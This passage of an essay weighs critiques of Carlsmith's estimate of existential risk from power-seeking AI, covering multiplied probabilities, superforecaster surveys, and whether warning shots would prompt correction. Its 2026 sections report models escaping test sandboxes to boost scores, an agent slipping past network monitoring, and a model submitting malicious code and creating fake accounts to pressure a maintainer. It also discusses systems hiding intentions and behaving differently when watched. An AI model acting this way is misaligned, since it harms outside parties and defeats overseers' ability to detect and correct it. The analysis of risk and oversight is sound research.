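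Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* describes the standard example, a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015 he listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. He gave Trump at most a 50% chance at each, and so at most about 2% overall. By late March Trump had passed four stages. Silver's figures then implied at most a 25% chance of the nomination, while prediction markets put it at 75%. *Multiple stage fallacy* says that the low forecast in August may have been reasonable, and that Silver's likelier mistake was to think that a candidate who had passed four stages would still have at most a 50% chance at each of the last two.

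Soares made the same objection to Carlsmith. He argued that someone who wants to seem reasonably uncertain will put each step near 50%, so six steps give about 1.5% and three give 12.5%, whatever the subject. Carlsmith, who had set out the argument in both six-step and three-step versions, estimated 5%, which lies between these figures. Soares thought that if the first premises prove true, they probably share a cause, so the later probabilities should be close to 100%. His own quick answers came to 69% for the six-step version and 77% for the three-step version, and he suspected that he had partly made the same mistake.

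Carlsmith replied that some predictions do require several separate things to happen, and that multiplying probabilities is right in those cases. His example was the chance that someone wins the lottery and is then struck by lightning while a shark eats them. He thought the case for AI catastrophe contains at least three claims that reasonable people can doubt largely separately: that the systems arrive, that alignment is a real problem, and that humanity fails to solve it and dies. But he agreed that common causes could link the premises, such as a fast take-off or a generally incompetent civilisation. He was also considering a higher figure for premise 5, because AI that does a trillion dollars of damage may often be able to take over completely.

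Soares also wanted forecasters to break survival into steps, as Carlsmith had done with catastrophe. If survival required at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem and a competent research culture, with probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of survival would be only 22.5%. Carlsmith pointed out that people might survive without all three. Lifland similarly thought, in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, that Carlsmith should have asked how humanity reaches a state where catastrophe is extremely unlikely, and that asking how it avoids catastrophe may have pushed reviewers towards low estimates. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes the opposite mistake, in which a forecaster lists many separate routes to an outcome, slightly overestimates the probability of each and gets a total that is too high.

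Of the six reviewers, Garfinkel provides the best evidence that the method affects the estimate. In a comment under Carlsmith's post about the reviews, he said that 0.4% was what his answers implied and that it had surprised him a little. He would have predicted "closer to a couple percent at the time". He was open to the possibility that the long chain of premises had biased the result downwards, even if the argument really does have that structure, and Carlsmith agreed. If Garfinkel's total had been 2%, Carlsmith's would have been about 2.5 times as high, instead of 13 times. Raising each of Garfinkel's six figures by just a quarter would close much of that gap, bringing his total to 1.5%.

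The objection applies less well to Thorstad, whose estimate does not come from a series of moderate doubts. His figures for alignment difficulty and disempowerment alone multiply to 1 in 200,000. One commenter on Carlsmith's post laughed at the total and recommended calibration training, in which people learn to match their confidence to how often they are right. Another replied that extreme probabilities are not wrong in principle, because anyone who considers millions of distinct possibilities must give most of them a tiny chance, or the probabilities will add up to more than 1. The second commenter still found some of the reviewers' numbers ridiculous.

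That defence works for a very specific prediction, such as a particular lottery ticket winning. It is harder to apply to Thorstad's 0.5% for disempowerment, because that figure is conditional on his other expectations having failed. In that scenario, alignment has proved much harder than he expected, which he gave a 0.1% chance, and misaligned systems have done over a trillion dollars of damage. Someone in that position would have good reason to distrust the reasoning that had made them so confident. But raising the 0.5% to 10% would still leave Thorstad's total at only 0.0004%, so his estimate depends mainly on whether 0.1% is right for alignment difficulty.

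### The superforecasters' answers

The 21 superforecasters first answered nearly the same questionnaire individually, in September 2022. They then discussed the questions as a team, other superforecasters joined them, and everyone could revise their answers until May 2023. Carlsmith compared the final medians with his own figures in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*.

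| Median | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | 67.5% | 85% | 50% | 30% | 13.5% | 76.5% | 0.3% |
| May 2023 | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 1% |

The superforecasters' final estimates were higher than Carlsmith's for the first three premises and much lower for the last three. Their final medians for premises 4 and 5 multiply to about 1.3%, compared with 26% for Carlsmith. Their low total therefore comes mainly from the stages after deployment, unlike Garfinkel's or Wallace's.

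Their answers are weak evidence on the multiple-stage objection, which holds that multiplication gives lower answers than direct judgement. Medians of separate questions need not multiply to the median total, and the two rounds point in opposite directions. The final medians multiply to about 0.2%, as Carlsmith noted, but the median total was 1%. In the first round, the medians multiply to 0.9% and the median total was 0.3%.

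Individual answers are more useful. Most forecasters gave a total that roughly matched the product of their own six answers, but two whom Good Judgment classed as AI experts gave much higher totals. One gave 5% when the product was 0.007%, and the other gave 15% when it was 0.4%. A non-expert gave a lower total, 12% when the product was 16%. The two experts' totals are what the objection predicts, although those forecasters may also have counted catastrophes outside the six premises.

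The superforecasters' estimates also depended on the wording of the question. When asked separately about artificial general intelligence (AGI), they gave a 40% chance that it would exist by 2070 and, if it did, a 6% chance of an existential catastrophe from loss of control by 2200. Their estimate for APS systems by 2070 was 80%, twice as high as for AGI. Carlsmith thought the two estimates were compatible because the definitions differ, but he was unsure that the difference justified so large a gap.

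Carlsmith lowered his own estimate only slightly in response. The written arguments he had read so far had not persuaded him much, and he was unsure how far to defer to superforecasters on long-term questions, where their record is less proven. He was especially reluctant to defer on premise 6, because he saw it as largely a question of ethics.

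## Whether early failures lead to caution, regulation and correction

Aschenbrenner and an anonymous software engineer on an AI research team, both reviewers outside the six, argued most explicitly that people would correct misaligned systems. Soares, Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts AI development, took the opposite view. These reviewers' probabilities for the two premises that depend most on correction differ widely.

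| | 4. High-impact failure | 5. Disempowerment | 4 × 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous engineer | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| Aschenbrenner | 65% | 20% | 13% |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 40% | 26% |
| Lifland | 90% | 80% | 72% |
| Kokotajlo | 90% | 95% | 86% |
| Soares | 95% | 95% | 90% |

The two optimists expect correction at different times. Aschenbrenner thinks AI may well do a trillion dollars of damage, after which people will probably regain control. The engineer thinks people will probably act before the damage gets that large, but will almost certainly lose if they don't.

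### The case for correction

In his answers on Open Philanthropy's form, Aschenbrenner began by noting that the world already contains powerful agents with bad aims. He named Amazon and China, which he described as having the brainpower of 1.4 billion people and the world's second-largest military. Competition and institutions keep both in check, and he expected them to do the same for AI. An APS system would appear in a world full of other advanced AI, including specialised cyber-defence systems, and people could use some of these systems against it. It would also need computing power, which depends on chips and data centres that a navy can blockade or a missile can destroy.

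Aschenbrenner also argued that societies are too afraid of new technology, and that they would take extraordinary steps to shut down AI that went wrong. He cited the decision to halt the Johnson & Johnson vaccine over extremely rare side effects in the middle of a pandemic. He also noted that in 2020 no country ran human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers, although an earlier vaccine would have been a huge competitive advantage. He therefore expected that any misaligned systems people deployed would be only subtly misaligned, such as one that maximises economic output and neglects opera.

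Carlsmith replied that having many competing actors does not by itself keep humans competitive. He imagined several very powerful systems, each trying to maximise clicks on a different website. The systems can hold one another in check, but humans can no longer compete with any of them, so humans lose power even though no single system has taken over. To avoid this, people would need either aligned systems as capable as the misaligned ones or a lasting advantage of another kind. Better cyber defence or control of computing power might provide one, but Carlsmith thought such advantages would probably be only a temporary fix if AI kept improving.

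He was also unsure that people could easily make one misaligned system fight another. They would have to control its incentives closely, which is almost the same problem as aligning it, and they would be tempted to give it more resources to help it win. Cutting off computing power might not be enough either, because a finished system may need much less than it took to train. Misaligned systems could also buy access, steal it or work under the protection of a company or government. Carlsmith accepted that Aschenbrenner's examples of caution were helpful, but pointed to gain-of-function research, in which scientists make pathogens more dangerous in order to study them, as a case where societies had not held back.

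Aschenbrenner doubted that many different systems would all fail in the same way. Carlsmith thought the failures might have a common cause, since if nobody knows how to align APS systems, everyone who builds one will build a misaligned one. Carlsmith also doubted that people would correct every attempt to gain power that fell short of a takeover. For example, a system that copied itself onto the internet and quietly made money might become one of the many problems the world lives with.

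This reply shows that human control does not follow from competition, but it does not show that humans would lose. The outcome depends on whether human defences keep up, and neither Aschenbrenner nor Carlsmith had evidence that settled this.

According to Carlsmith's summary, the anonymous engineer was optimistic that warning shots and feedback loops would prevent high-impact failures. The engineer found the comparison with climate change misleading because far more actors can emit carbon than will be able to build APS systems, and a small group should find it easier to agree on limits. The engineer also suggested that developers may need better control over AI decisions to make AI more capable, in which case safety and capability would improve together.

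### The case against relying on warning shots

Kokotajlo thought that much of the optimism about AI depends on warning shots, or at least goes along with expecting them, but that there are many ways suitable ones might not come. A failure may be too minor to alarm anyone, or come too late to act on. Capable systems may also hide their intentions, just as sailors planning a mutiny keep quiet until they are strong enough to win. The captain may get no warning even if the sailors' strength grows gradually. Kokotajlo was also pessimistic about how well civilisation would respond to a warning.

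Soares argued that few systems would be capable enough to do a trillion dollars of damage but too weak to kill everyone. He expected small improvements in the quality of thinking to greatly increase what a system can do. For example, a million hours of work by six-year-olds might be useless for a task that fourteen-year-olds could do in the same time. If AI makes the equivalent progress in a weekend, developers may never see a stage at which failures are serious but still correctable.

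Soares expected that people would not act on a warning even if one came. He called the coronavirus a $10 trillion warning shot about pandemics, and bet that the world would still not stop gain-of-function research, even though only a handful of academics are behind it, while AI has enormous business interests behind it. He added that AI developers could always blame a failure on the system being too stupid. Carlsmith found the pandemic example fairly compelling, but countered that Chernobyl and Three Mile Island were much smaller disasters and still changed nuclear policy. If a rogue AI crashed the financial system and killed 50 million people before anyone stopped it, he could readily imagine research bans and countries threatening to bomb one another's computing centres.

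Soares also expected developers under pressure to persuade themselves that a system was safe despite signs that it wasn't. Nanda may have had this in mind when complaining that Carlsmith paid too little attention to bias. Carlsmith answered that some kinds of incompetence help, such as slow bureaucracy and exaggerated fear of new technology. He also thought the image of one big "deploy" button was misleading, since developers can release a system in limited settings, learn from its failures and withdraw it.

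Lifland was concerned about the number of actors, because stopping one dangerous system does not make the world safe if another developer can build the next one. He suggested that the main developers might reach a state in which nobody deploys such systems by slowing down together, using safe AI to detect dangerous AI, and doing far more alignment research in the meantime. Carlsmith agreed that such a state is necessary. The engineer's point about the small number of actors helps only while that number stays small. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, already writes of "a sizable number of actors" able to build powerful AI.

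### Caution at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

No AI failure has yet caused close to $1 trillion of damage. Events since the reviews can therefore show how developers and governments react to small failures, but not whether they could stop a large one.

The most important of these failures became public in July 2026. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities with some safeguards switched off. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how the models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. They were trying to get a higher score on the test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

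OpenAI then paused two weeks of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results, and kept its largest planned run on hold, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic argued that its own guardrails made such a pause unnecessary. Axios noted in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that both companies slowed some of their work, but neither stopped. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gave OpenAI credit, reasoning that a company must be willing to act when it has little to give up before it will act when it has a lot to give up. But he did not regard the pause as a lasting commitment.

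In a second incident, on 20 September, an agent that OpenAI was training to search an offline copy of the web found a gap in the network controls and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). Monitoring did raise an alert within 15 minutes, and it reached human reviewers three minutes later, as the Beijing newspaper 北京商报 reported in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). OpenAI stopped the run and then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until 1 October.

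The incident bears on Garfinkel's argument that trainers can penalise power-seeking until a system stops doing it. He expected clumsy attempts that people would notice, and people did notice this one. But the agent escaped even though, 北京商报 reported, the run's reward system already penalised such escapes, which shows that having a penalty in place is not enough. The incident does not refute Garfinkel, because it was a single case in an unfinished training run and reaching a chatbot is far from conquest.

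OpenAI also changed its procedures. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, OpenAI said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Its aspiration was for this documentation to amount to a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk of the kind used in aviation. By November it had introduced safety cases and reviews before a model moves from research to staff use and before release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* also describes training without live internet access and a central system that can halt a job's model output within 35 seconds.

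These steps give some support to Aschenbrenner's view that people react strongly when new technology goes wrong, and to the engineer's faith in feedback loops. They also fit Tarsney's relative optimism about avoiding high-impact failures. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the Hugging Face breach was the first he had experienced "viscerally". That supports Nanda's view that decisions about AI involve more than weighing benefits against drawbacks, but in this case the feeling made a developer more cautious.

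However, both pauses concerned training and testing, and ChatGPT remained available during the September pause. Both escapes were closer to what Carlsmith calls unintentional deployment, which he considered less important than deliberate decisions to deploy. On 1 September, between the two pauses, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that its new model, Astra, could find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance. OpenAI planned to release it with stronger safeguards. This shows that a developer with recent experience of failures is still willing to release a very dangerous technology if it trusts its safeguards. It is not evidence that OpenAI would release a system it believed to be misaligned, because a model can have dangerous abilities without having misaligned objectives.

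Anthropic became more cautious over the same months. In September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the improvement of AI so that safety work can keep up, and that commercial incentives could drive a race to the bottom. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, by at least six weeks. He said that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

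In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Kokotajlo founded, gave a median estimate that Anthropic's training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days. Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research during the delay, and its competitors have not stopped. The estimate comes from a model built by people who were already worried, but even if it is ten times too low, the delay would postpone those capabilities by about a month at most. One company can be sincerely cautious and still make little difference to when dangerous capabilities arrive, as Carlsmith's discussion of competition and Lifland's of many actors would suggest.

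Other critics doubt that companies should set the pace at all. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei about the race to the bottom but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that temporary slowdowns were a good first step but the industry needed predictable pacing that outsiders could verify.

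### Regulation and coordination

US states have acted first. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires developers with over $500 million in annual revenue to report serious incidents within 72 hours. Fines for a first violation reach $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027 and will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

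These laws should make warning shots harder to hide, which helps with part of the problem Kokotajlo raises. But developers cannot report failures they have not noticed, and publishing a framework does not oblige a company to hold back a risky system. The laws are also not good evidence that failures lead to regulation, because California's was in force before the summer's incidents, and Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in July, the month the Hugging Face breach became public.

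Federal proposals go further, but none is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), published by the AI policy publication Transformer, compares three of them. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable for certain unintended harms, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, though most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. All three would let the government block dangerous models, which is much closer to what Aschenbrenner expected of a frightened society.

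Soares predicted that business interests would overpower any such response. So far, the companies' public positions have been more mixed. OpenAI cited the Hugging Face incident as a reason for stronger standards across the industry. Amodei proposed principles for legislation that include audits, evaluators inside companies and a limit on how fast AI improves itself (Mowshowitz 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). A company risks little by publicly supporting regulation before a bill passes, and the bills that would restrict developers most have not passed.

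National laws also don't cover developers in other countries. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that it may still be good to start at home, although the group's earlier plan put international coordination first. In November 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen. Trump said they had agreed that some joint guardrails were needed but gave no details, Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Neither government put that agreement in a written statement after the talks, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

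A binding rule of that kind would address Levinstein's concern that humans might voluntarily hand power to AI, at least in the military. A spoken agreement with no way to verify compliance gives each side little reason to trust the other. The talks are evidence against the view that rival powers would refuse even to discuss limits, but they fall far short of the worldwide moratorium that Aschenbrenner imagined after a frightening failure.

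### What developers learned from a failed test

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and its cyber safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute found no resulting harm. It then replayed the scenario, as described in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). The model attacked no less often when told that the target was a real person unconnected to the test, even though it often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful.

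The result is another reason not to rely on answers like the one GPT-4o gave Thorstad, because a model can identify an act as harmful and still do it when it has a task to complete.

Anthropic published its own assessment of the episode, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), and called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Over the summer it also reviewed more than 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and disclosed three cases in which its models had escaped the test environment because an outside partner's network was misconfigured. Two affected companies had not noticed until Anthropic told them. 北京商报 reported that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work and paused non-essential training.

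This is better than the wasted warning Soares predicted, and it happened without a disaster. But the two companies noticed nothing, which shows that people outside the laboratories may not see a failure even when it affects them.

It is also unclear how much the models have improved. Newer Claude models attacked less often when the institute ran the scenario on them, but said more often that they were being tested. They may have become less willing to attack, or better at recognising when someone is watching. Carlsmith warned in 2021 that penalising bad behaviour could produce either result, and that developers might not be able to tell which had occurred.
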